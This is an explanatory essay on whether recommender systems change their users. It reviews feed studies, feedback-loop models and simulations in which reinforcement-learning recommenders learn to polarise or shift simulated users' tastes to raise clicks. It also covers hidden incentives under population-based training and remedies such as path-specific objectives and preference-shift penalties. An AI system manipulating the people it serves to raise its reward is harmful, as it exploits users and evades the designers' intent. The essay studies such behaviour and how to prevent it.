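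About 7 of every 100 responses are replies. X's 2023 weighting counted a reply 27 times as much as a like, so those replies count for roughly as much as 184 likes. If the other 93 responses are all likes, replies supply about two-thirds of the total. This rough estimate assumes that X's predictions match real behaviour on average and that the 2023 weight still applied in late 2024.

The proposed loop then works like this:

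1. A user sees a post that offends their values and replies to object.
2. X records the reply as engagement, without registering that the user was objecting.
3. The ranking network raises its estimate of how likely this user is to reply to similar posts.
4. The heavy weight on replies moves those posts above others that the user would have liked.
5. The user sees more posts to object to, and some of the new replies start the loop again.

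The loop can occur while the user's values stay the same, as long as the system misinterprets replies. It therefore supports premise 2 without requiring premise 3, that feeds change their users.

The study is observational. The researchers recorded feeds and responses but didn't change either, so they can't show that replying caused the mismatch, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. They also had little data on replies. With a reply rate of 6.8%, the 961 responses they could analyse, from 149 people, include only about 65 replies.

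Popularity could also explain the difference between the parties. Posts that were popular across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a ranking that favoured popular posts would have suited Democrats less, whatever they replied to. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein mentions both explanations and declines to choose between them.

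In the study's figures, likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of responses, went mostly to posts that fitted users' values. Only Democrats' replies leaned, on average, towards posts that didn't fit their values, and only slightly. Stanford HAI's publicity for the study goes further than the data support, saying that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they find agreeable.

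X didn't respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied publicly that the finding "is no longer true". He wrote that the system's reply predictions had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts written to provoke), and that X had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. He said that in July 2026 X gave predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) seems to describe the same change, as a boost for posts by people who follow each other.

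Bier's answer supports the proposed loop, since a former executive is saying that angry replies did bring people more ragebait. It is also consistent with the study, whose data are almost two years older than the change. The fix is plausible because scoring friends' posts higher pushes strangers' posts down the feed.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Bier gave no data for it. The code that X published in August raises the reply weight for friends' posts from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase rather than a 15-fold one. A reply to a stranger's post still counts ten times as much as a like. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's close reading of X's later code, describes labels for posts that fish for replies and a note that predicted replies to those posts don't count towards their ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched this on.

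### News feeds built by young adults

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants spent one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, reacting to whatever caught their attention. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but in the mock feed they had engaged about equally with both.

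The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post in the mock feed and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. Of the 38 people they could classify, 34 had a gap. This definition is broad. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone could tap on one low-quality post, give that kind of post close to an equal share of the coins and still count as having a gap. The researchers wanted to learn how people explain the gap, so they left out the four people without one. Their final sample of 20 therefore can't show how common such gaps are.

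In interviews, these 20 people built a news feed for one of three invented characters: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They chose and ordered posts from a set of 15. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked posts by total engagement. The participants' feeds resembled it less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top.

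Total engagement measures overall popularity, so this comparison gives little evidence of whether one person's clicks reflect that person's wishes. Four of the 20 also built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a platform would, and the other two wanted trustworthy news but couldn't tell which outlets were reliable.

The participants' feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement-ranked feed did, whereas stated preferences narrowed the range of views in the Twitter audit. The tasks may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues gave people a politically balanced set of posts and asked them to choose for somebody else, while Twitter users were choosing for themselves. People may value balance more when they are choosing what someone else reads. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao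 and colleagues, 2025) proposes feeds built around users' values. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could also become echo chambers.

### Whether people say what they think sounds good

All three studies rely on people to report their own wishes or values accurately. Economists tend to trust behaviour more, partly because survey respondents may want to make a good impression, a problem known as social desirability bias. Twitter users might say they don't want angry political posts because that is the respectable answer, yet enjoy reading them.

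Milli and colleagues reduced this risk by asking about particular tweets instead of "divisive content". They also mixed the two feeds, which made it hard for participants to please the researchers by rating the algorithm's choices lower. But the ranked feed contained more hostile tweets, so any reluctance to admit liking hostility would still have lowered its ratings. The order of the questions may have strengthened this effect, because participants said whether a political tweet was hostile just before saying whether they wanted to see more like it.

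The answers are better evidence against the objection. If participants had wanted to appear civil, they would probably have rejected attacks on their opponents, but such attacks were as common in the feed built from their answers as in Twitter's own. Participants were evidently willing to admit some unattractive tastes, though many partisans may see nothing shameful in attacking the other side.

Epstein and colleagues found that participants' stated values matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted, which suggests that people weren't merely claiming admirable values. The check is incomplete because a repost is public and may also be meant to impress. If participants exaggerated how much they cared about others, the ranking would look worse than it was, because it held back posts about caring.

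Kim and colleagues took the most deliberate precautions. They didn't label the posts by quality, and they gave people only ten coins, so approving of one post left less for the others. In the interviews, participants chose for an invented character so that they wouldn't have to defend their own tastes. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the answers less like how people think about their own feeds. It may even have encouraged respectable answers, because participants were deciding what somebody else ought to read.

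Another way to test the objection is to give people what they say they ideally want and see how they respond. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Stated ideals therefore seem to reflect something people care about.

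Surveys record only whether people say they would return, but platforms can see whether they come back. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in the ranking can improve user retention. Answers people gave only to make themselves look good would be unlikely to have that effect.

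## How a recommender can change its users, by accident or as a means to reward

Russell's argument also depends on feeds changing people (premise 3) and a learning algorithm exploiting this (premise 5). Suppose a recommender shows someone cookery videos, and the videos make that person keener on cookery. If it chose the videos because the person already clicks on them, the change is a side effect. If it chose them because they would make the person keener and so likely to click more, the change is a means to reward, as Russell claims. The feed could look the same either way, so researchers have mostly studied the difference in mathematical models and simulations.

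### Side effects

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a very simple loop. A user's opinion on some issue is a number between 0 and 1. The recommender assumes that people engage with what they agree with, so it shows content with a stance of 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content with a stance of 0 to everyone else. Each item pulls the user's opinion towards it:

new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × stance of the item

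α measures how easily the user is swayed. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty items. The recommender chooses each item based only on the user's current opinion, and it would follow the same rule if opinions never changed.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when this kind of loop drives interests to extremes. In their model, a user's interest in each item has no upper or lower limit, and it changes as the system shows the item and the user clicks or doesn't. They call the system weakly degenerate if interests keep reaching new extremes, even if they sometimes come back, and strongly degenerate if interests move away from where they started and never return. Random fluctuations can be enough to cause weak degeneracy. Strong degeneracy occurs when interest reinforces itself, so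 that high interest tends to rise further and low interest to fall further.

A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose each click on an item raises the user's interest by δ, and each time the user ignores it their interest falls by δ. If p is the chance of a click, then on average:

change in interest = p × δ − (1 − p) × δ = (2p − 1) × δ

Interest tends to rise when p is above one half and fall when p is below one half. Higher interest also makes a click more likely, so the further a user's interest has moved, the more strongly it tends to keep moving in the same direction.

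Jiang and colleagues compared how fast users' interests drifted under five recommenders. An accurate model of the user sped up the drift, but even a recommender that served items at random caused some drift. To slow it, they suggest showing items whose appeal the system is unsure of (exploration) and continually adding new items to the pool.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, an analysis first posted in 2024, study a recommender that doesn't allow for the possibility that users change. It estimates a user's tastes from past responses, on the assumption that they are fixed, and picks each item with a probability proportional to

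exp(a × estimated appeal of the item)

When a is 0, the system chooses items at random, and when a is large, it almost always shows the item it currently estimates the user likes best. Each recommendation also shifts the user's tastes slightly towards the item shown, and these shifts shrink over time.

When *a* is small, every user ends up with the same tastes, whatever they started with. Above a critical value of *a*, there are several possible end points, and a user's early preferences help determine which one they reach. In an example with three items, three users with different starting tastes end up at the same point when *a* is 7, but at different points when *a* is 8. When *a* is very large, the user comes to prefer the one item that the system keeps recommending.

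The algorithm does no planning in any of these cases, and its estimates eventually match the user's real tastes, even though it wrongly treats them as fixed. An engineer who checked only its forecasts would therefore find nothing wrong. Exploring more also changes users, because a system that explores heavily draws everyone towards the same mixture of the available items.

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical study on Facebook's research site, describes a more worrying form of the loop, in which the system ends up showing a user mainly objectionable videos and the user may start seeking them out.

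All these models assume that exposure changes interest, so they can't be evidence that it does. Some also assume that people engage only with what they agree with, which De Pasquale and colleagues admit is a simplification. The models do establish that if premise 3 is true, ordinary recommenders could make people's tastes narrower or more extreme without any incentive to do so.

### When changing a user pays

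An invented example shows how changing users could become a means to reward. A recommender can show a user neutral content, which averages 0.3 clicks a step. It can instead spend five steps showing other content that gets only 0.1 clicks a step but changes the user so that later steps get 0.6.

| Steps completed | Clicks from neutral content | Clicks from changing the user first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
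| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 15.5 |

Changing the user earns one fewer click than showing neutral content over the first five steps, but pulls ahead in total clicks at the ninth. A long-horizon recommender that counts clicks over all 30 steps will therefore choose to change the user, if it has enough data to discover the effect. A myopic recommender considers only the current step. It chooses neutral content at the first step because that earns 0.3 expected clicks rather than 0.1, and it makes the same choice at every later step.

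Giving distant steps less weight can remove this advantage. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before it and the user never leaves. Changing the user then pays only if

0.1 + 0.5 × γ⁵ > 0.3

which requires γ to be above about 0.83. A recommender that discounts the future more steeply than this sticks to neutral content, even though its reward formally includes every future click.

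A myopic recommender can still change the user by accident. If the other content earned 0.4 clicks a step from the start, a myopic recommender would choose it immediately, and the user would change just as much. The two cases differ in what the recommender would do if the content had no effect on the user's tastes. The myopic recommender would still choose it for the 0.4 clicks a step, but the long-horizon recommender in the original example would go back to neutral content, because the other content would earn only 3 clicks in 30 steps.

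In Russell's version of the argument, the system gains by making users more predictable. The next table compares three users whose habits the system has already learned. The system shows each user the better of two items, A and B, and predicts whether they will click.

| User | Chance of clicking A | Chance of clicking B | Clicks per recommendation | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
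| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Uninterested | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |

As in the earlier example of cooking and politics, the one-sided user and the undecided user have the same average interest in the two items. The one-sided user clicks more only because the system can predict which item to show. The uninterested user is just as predictable but rarely clicks, so predictability increases a click-based reward only when the predicted response is positive.

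A system scored on forecast accuracy would do equally well with the one-sided and uninterested users, so it could improve its score by making users lose interest. Platforms measure both accuracy and engagement, so anyone arguing about what "the algorithm" gains from predictable users has to specify which score they mean.

### Tracing the route through the user

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a causal influence diagram to show how a recommender's choices can affect its reward. The diagram connects a decision, the things it affects and the reward with arrows from causes to effects.

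They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for interests that the records don't capture. Since what people read can change their interests, the diagram also needs an arrow from the recommendation to the user's later interests.

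Leaving out the repeated time steps, the recommendation can then affect reward by two routes:

- recommendation → later behaviour → reward
- recommendation → hidden interests → later behaviour → reward

The designers intended the direct route, in which the system shows something the user likes and the user clicks. On the other route, the system gains reward by changing what the user likes. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can use its influence over that variable to raise its reward. A diagram shows where this is possible, because the variable must lie on a chain of arrows from the decision to the reward. The diagram can't show whether the influence would raise the reward, which depends on numbers like the 0.1 and 0.6 in the example above.

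User tampering is the use of this influence over users' interests or opinions to raise later engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish two claims about it:

- Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender is able to influence the user's hidden interests and would gain expected reward by doing so.
- A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made had the same training taken place in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

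In the 30-step example, tampering is learnable for the long-horizon recommender because 15.5 is more than 9. The recommender exploits tampering only if training leads it to choose the other content, which might not happen if, for example, it never tries five steps of that content in a row. Exploitation therefore depends on the policy that training produces, whereas learnability can be calculated from a model. Kasirzadeh and Evans, and separately Micah Carroll and colleagues, have examined such policies by training recommenders on simulated users.

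The definition of exploitation also covers helpful influence, such as introducing someone to a subject they come to love, and it may cover some myopic recommenders. If reading hostile articles makes left-wing users more left-wing, a system can learn something about a user's present views from a record full of such articles that it couldn't learn if views were fixed. A myopic recommender could therefore learn to respond to that record differently than it would if views were fixed, without having shown anything in order to change the user. The definition describes what to look for on real platforms but doesn't supply a test, because nobody can retrain a deployed system in a world where its recommendations have no effect.

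Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why several remedies for reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that computes its own reward, don't work for recommenders. In a recommender, the function that turns clicks into reward stays the same, but the person doing the clicking changes. The remedies require that hidden variables have no effect on what the system later observes. A recommender can't meet this condition, because it learns people's hidden preferences by observing their behaviour.

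One remedy that might transfer to recommenders is to build a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks the frozen model predicts. Changing the real user then doesn't increase the recommender's reward. But if someone becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, the system will keep recommending items based on their old interests. Updating the model would require a way to distinguish changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

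### Incentives that a myopic learner can't see

The diagram concerns recommenders that look ahead, but most published ranking formulas score only the next response. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a learner designed to be myopic could still change its users. They define auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs. Such shifts can be desirable. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its own data because drivers brake and avoid the crashes it predicted.

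A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can make its users easier to predict in two ways. It can change what existing users are interested in, or change who uses the service by driving hard-to-predict people away. De Pasquale and colleagues show how a platform can change who uses it by accident. In their example, a platform starts with 1,000 users, 495 from one group and 505 from another. The first group is slightly less interested in what the platform carries, so its members have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, compared with 50% for the others. People who get none leave, and newcomers tend to resemble those who remain, so the first group dwindles to a small share of users.

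Krueger and colleagues describe a learner's relation to an incentive in four terms:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *hidden* if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.
- It is *revealed* if the learner would pick it up given enough of both.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

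If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender can have an incentive to drive the rest away. A recommender that gets no data on how its choices affect who comes back can't learn to do this, so the incentive is hidden from it. Even when the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which recommendations make people leave.

A recommender that does not change its users may have no incentive to do so, or may not have learned how, so the absence of bad behaviour is hard to interpret. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tiny environments, which they call unit tests, where a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

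The first is a forecasting task. The learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each of which averages zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes easy to guess. Guessing that high adds a little over 0.25 to the learner's squared error now but reduces its error later. A learner passes if it keeps guessing zero.

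The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The learner's reward each round is as follows:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time, and it passes the test if it does. The names are confusing because cooperating corresponds to using a few recommendations to change a user so that they click more later.

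Ordinary myopic learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning machine-learning systems. It trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. The reward stayed the same and each learner was still myopic, but many populations now failed, especially when they were large and the replacement was frequent.

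Selection can favour behaviour that the individual learners aren't trained to produce. A copy that happens to cooperate for several rounds collects the benefits of its earlier moves, so it can score well when the copies are compared and replace one that defected. Krueger and colleagues also found failures when they compared copies after every round, where a longer time horizon can't be the explanation. They suggest that a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to be receiving the reward for that.

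The same confusion can arise without a population. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs even though it was set to ignore future rewards. Because it usually repeated its last move, cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection −0.5, and it didn't separate the effect of the present move from that of the previous one. This happened only when the researchers gave it a particular starting memory, so it may be rare. Still, setting a system's horizon to one step doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

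Companies select among feeds in a similar way when they run A/B tests, and a test that runs for weeks counts the clicks each version's users make later. This could favour a feed that changes people, even if every score inside the feed concerns only the next response. But a company compares far fewer versions than the 1,000 learners in the unit tests' largest populations, and its staff can reject a version for reasons other than its test results.

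To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step, so that any benefit from its earlier actions went to whichever learner came next. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. For a platform, the equivalent would be to keep moving users between versions of the feed, so that no version would be rewarded for having changed them.

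### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next tried population-based training on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user visits, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Two rules then change the users:

- The user's type becomes more likely to visit again, by an amount that depends on its interest in the top article.
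- That type's interest in the topic of the top article increases, whether or not anyone clicked on it.

The recommenders were small neural networks trained to predict clicks. In each trial, 20 of them learned in parallel, each with its own copy of the site. With population-based training, the best predictors replaced the worst every ten steps.

This made the networks accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and sped up the change in who visited. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made almost all the visits.

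Better predictions could explain some of the extra drift, because an accurate recommender shows people the same favourite topic more often. The researchers therefore compared the two kinds of training at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, but above 60% it caused more, both in users' interests and in who used the site. They conclude that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

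The researchers wrote the shift into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection among recommenders can increase an existing shift, not that news sites change their readers. The increase occurred only when the types of user started out roughly equal in number and visiting habits changed faster than interests.

On the news site, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and without that training it mainly hampered learning. In the unit tests every copy of the environment stayed much the same, but each copy of the news site developed its own readership, so a policy that suited one could be wrong for the next.

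### Rewarding only some of the effects

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to change users by changing what the system learns to maximise. They start from the observation that it is hard to write down which preferences a user should have. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm, and they give users' preferences as an example.

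Their method trains the system on only part of an action's effect on reward, leaving out any effect that comes through the delicate part, here the user's preferences. The designer predicts how those preferences would develop under some default behaviour, such as random recommendations. The designer then calculates the reward as if they had developed that way, whatever the system actually showed.

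In the 30-step example, the default user would keep clicking on neutral content at a rate of 0.3 per step. Five steps of the other content followed by 25 of neutral content would score 5 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.3 = 8, instead of 15.5. Neutral content throughout still scores 9, so changing the user no longer raises the score.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path. A robot trained in the usual way pushes the person into a river. One trained with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its reward is calculated as if the person stayed put. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. A recommender trained like this would similarly adapt to a user who became interested in politics independently,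 but would earn no reward for causing that interest. This avoids the problem with a permanently frozen model, provided that the system can detect the user's current interests.

The method also differs from rewarding the recommender for keeping users the same. Such a reward would favour preventing every change in users, including one that came from a good argument.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in Krueger's news simulation. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their visiting habits, because they thought a site could fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. They tried three defaults: random recommendations, interests fixed at their starting point, and interests that changed as each user's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly at every step. All three slowed the drift in interests, and random recommendations slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy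 stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer.

Context swapping looked promising early in the same experiment because it slowed learning. But it later made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests eventually drifted further. Farquhar and colleagues add that a learner returns in time to environments it has already altered, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

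Path-specific objectives didn't stop the drift either. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. The method removes the recommender's incentive to change users, but not the changes it causes as a side effect. It is safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm.

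The method would also be difficult to apply to real people. The designer needs a correct diagram of what affects what, and a way to observe beliefs and interests that users may never express. Someone also has to make a moral judgment about which changes in a person are delicate and which a company may fairly seek.

The method is also hard to apply because, beyond a single step, no experiment can isolate the effect it needs without extra assumptions. The experiment would have to show how a user who had seen a set of recommendations would behave if they had the interests of someone who hadn't seen them. A simulation can calculate this, but a platform would have to approximate it.

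Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences might be fairly stable, because these preferences already withstand pressure from many competing sides. But they also say that the content that most interests a user, given their present view of the world, may radicalise them, and that even a recommender with no incentive to change users would show it.

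## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Premise 5 is that a learning algorithm can find and exploit the chance to gain by changing its users. Researchers have tested this by training recommenders on simulated users, whose tastes the researchers know exactly at every moment. Krueger and colleagues' recommenders learned only to predict the next click. Later simulations use reinforcement learning with a reward that covers many steps.

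### A recommender that learned to polarise

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each time, it picks a post from one of three sources, which are consistently left-wing, centrist or right-wing, and earns one point if the user clicks. Its only information about the user's opinions comes from counts of the posts it has shown from each source and the clicks they received.

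Five kinds of user take part, with these starting chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simulated users change according to a single rule. Each time a left-wing user is shown a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't rise above 0.75. Left-wing posts have the equivalent effect on right-wing users, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research suggesting that seeing opposing posts can strengthen people's existing views, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

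They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward that each choice will lead to. They used its basic form because, with enough training, it provably finds the best available policy. With left-wing users, the recommender learned to work in three phases:

1. **Profile.** In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the user's clicks revealed which way they leaned.
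2. **Polarise.** In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on.
3. **Satisfy.** In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on than at the start.

Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists got mostly centrist posts, with no polarising phase, which suggests that the recommender was responding to its effect on users and not just favouring variety. The same three phases appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the trained recommender on types of user absent from its training, such as one who clicked on 50% of left-wing posts and 5% of the others.

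The researchers wrote the rule that opposing posts polarise people, but they didn't program these phases. The algorithm learned to exploit the rule from clicks alone.

### How much the polarising was worth

Whether the strategy gets more clicks depends on how strongly each opposing post affects the user. In this example, the recommender already knows the strong-left user's leaning, and it shows them some right-wing posts first and left-wing posts for the rest of the session. This table gives the expected clicks from 30 posts for two invented sizes of the effect.

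| Right-wing posts shown first | Each raises left-wing clicking by 10% | Each raises it by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| 7 | 18.0 | 11.3 |
| 15 | 12.8 | 9.6 |

With the larger effect, seven right-wing posts raise total clicks by half, but with the smaller one, even a single right-wing post lowers the total. The break-even point is an increase of about 2.6% per post, so a recommender trained on users who were slightly harder to polarise would have learned not to polarise them.

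Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude recommender that does no planning. It picks posts at random for the first third of the session, then always shows posts from the source that has drawn the most clicks per post. Its total reward was similar to the trained recommender's, which seems to undercut the claim that a recommender benefits from manipulating users. If such a simple rule can get about as many clicks, a company has little to gain from a system that polarises people.

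But the crude recommender also polarises users by accident, because about three of its ten random posts come from the side the user opposes. In the example with the 10% effect, it would collect about 13.3 clicks from the strong-left user if it then showed only left-wing posts. That is more than the 12 clicks from showing left-wing posts throughout, even though its posts are random for a third of the session. The comparison therefore shows that deliberate polarising added few clicks beyond those already gained from accidental polarising. Measuring how much a recommender gains by changing users would require comparing the trained recommender with the best policy for users who can't change.

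Q-learning is designed to find the policy with the highest reward, even when a safer one earns almost as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that it learned the polarising strategy each time they retrained it. A company's recommender could easily miss such a small advantage, because its data would be much noisier than the simulation's and the larger systems that companies use are not guaranteed to find the best policy. If engineers knew their system had learned the strategy, they could also remove it with little loss of reward.

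Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, produced a different result from a similar setup. Sparr simulated users with political beliefs on a scale from −1 to 1. A user's beliefs move towards content that is close to them and away from content that is far from them. Users who get too many posts they don't want may leave. Sparr trained one recommender to maximise clicks and keep users from leaving, another to get clicks only on extreme content, and a third to get clicks only on moderate content.

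| Recommender | Share of posts clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule, no planning | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme content | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks on moderate content | 51% | 23% |

The recommender rewarded for all clicks shifted beliefs little on average, but it gathered users into two clusters, one on each side. It showed hardly any extreme content. The recommender rewarded for extreme clicks drove most users to the ends of the scale. It first showed some users milder content, which built up their engagement and made them easier to influence.

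The two simulations differ on premise 4, that some changed users engage more. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' model, polarised users click more. In Sparr's, a click depends mainly on how close the post is to the user's beliefs, so an extremist reading extreme posts clicks no more often than a moderate reading moderate ones. Changing users' beliefs therefore does little to increase clicks. Both algorithms did what their rewards favoured, so whether they polarised users depended largely on each model's assumptions about those users.

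### Users who become easier to predict

Russell's version of the argument concerns predictability. He and his colleagues built a simulation around it, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022).

They represent a user's taste as a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing, and give every item a direction too. An item that points the same way as the user's taste has an engagement value of 1. One at right angles is worth 0 and one pointing the opposite way is worth −1. At each step the recommender offers a mixture of items, and the user picks one according to this rule:

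chance of picking an item ∝ its share of the mixture × exp(β × its engagement value)

β measures how consistently users follow their tastes. Suppose half the items match the user's taste exactly and half lie at right angles to it. If β is 1, the user picks a matching item 73% of the time. If β is 4, the figure is 98%. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the taste itself, with a low peak of 1 at 80° and a high peak of 4 at 270°. Users start at around 130°, so the most profitable tastes are a long way from their own.

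The simulated users drift towards tastes that make them happier with the feed they expect. They expect future feeds to resemble whatever is most common in the current one, so a recommender can shift their tastes by repeatedly offering one kind of item. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences.

The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but much less. Some of the change was therefore a side effect of serving people what they currently liked, and planning ahead added to it. The long-horizon recommender also got 31% more engagement (7.49 against 5.71).

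### Natural preference shifts and a penalty for departing from them

Engagement counts the same whether or not the system changed the user's tastes, so Carroll and colleagues looked for a standard the recommender couldn't influence. They didn't want to treat every change as harmful, because tastes also change for other reasons. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see all available content and choose freely among it. No such people exist, so they used a random recommender as a stand-in and called the changes users undergo with it natural preference shifts. In their simulation, users' tastes naturally drifted towards 80°, away from the region where the long-horizon recommender took them.

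The researchers then gave each item a user picked three scores, based on the user's current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had with the random recommender. The first score measures ordinary engagement. The penalised recommenders learned to maximise the sum of all three, so an item was worth less if it appealed to users only after the system had changed their tastes.

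| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement and the lowest combined score. Judged by users' initial tastes, the items they chose were about as valuable as items unrelated to those tastes, and they were even less valuable when judged by users' natural tastes. Adding the penalty kept users much closer to both their initial and natural tastes.

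The penalised recommender's high combined score is unsurprising, because it learned to maximise that score. The fall in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28 or about 30%, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Compared with the ordinary myopic recommender, however, the loss is only about 8%, so a platform that has never trained its feed to look ahead would lose much less engagement by switching to the penalised recommender than one that has. The penalised myopic recommender got more engagement than the ordinary one, but this may have been luck, since Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

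The penalty also leaves the recommender with some incentive to change users. Unlike Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives, Carroll's objective still counts in full any engagement that comes through changed interests. The recommender can therefore score higher overall by changing users if this raises engagement by more than it lowers the other two scores.

The standard is debatable because a random recommender influences people too. Also, someone who discovers a lasting love of opera through good recommendations has departed from their natural path as much as someone drawn into a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless or welcome changes. They intend it as a cautious way to flag policies that need a closer look.

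### Predicting the shift before launch

Carroll and colleagues could calculate these scores in the simulation because they knew how users changed. A platform would have to estimate those changes from its logs, so they tested whether a neural network could learn how users change from records of what users had seen and picked. They gave it 7,500 histories of ten choices each. At each step, the network estimated the user's current tastes, and the choice rule turned these into a prediction of the next pick. Training adjusted the network until its predictions fitted the actual picks.

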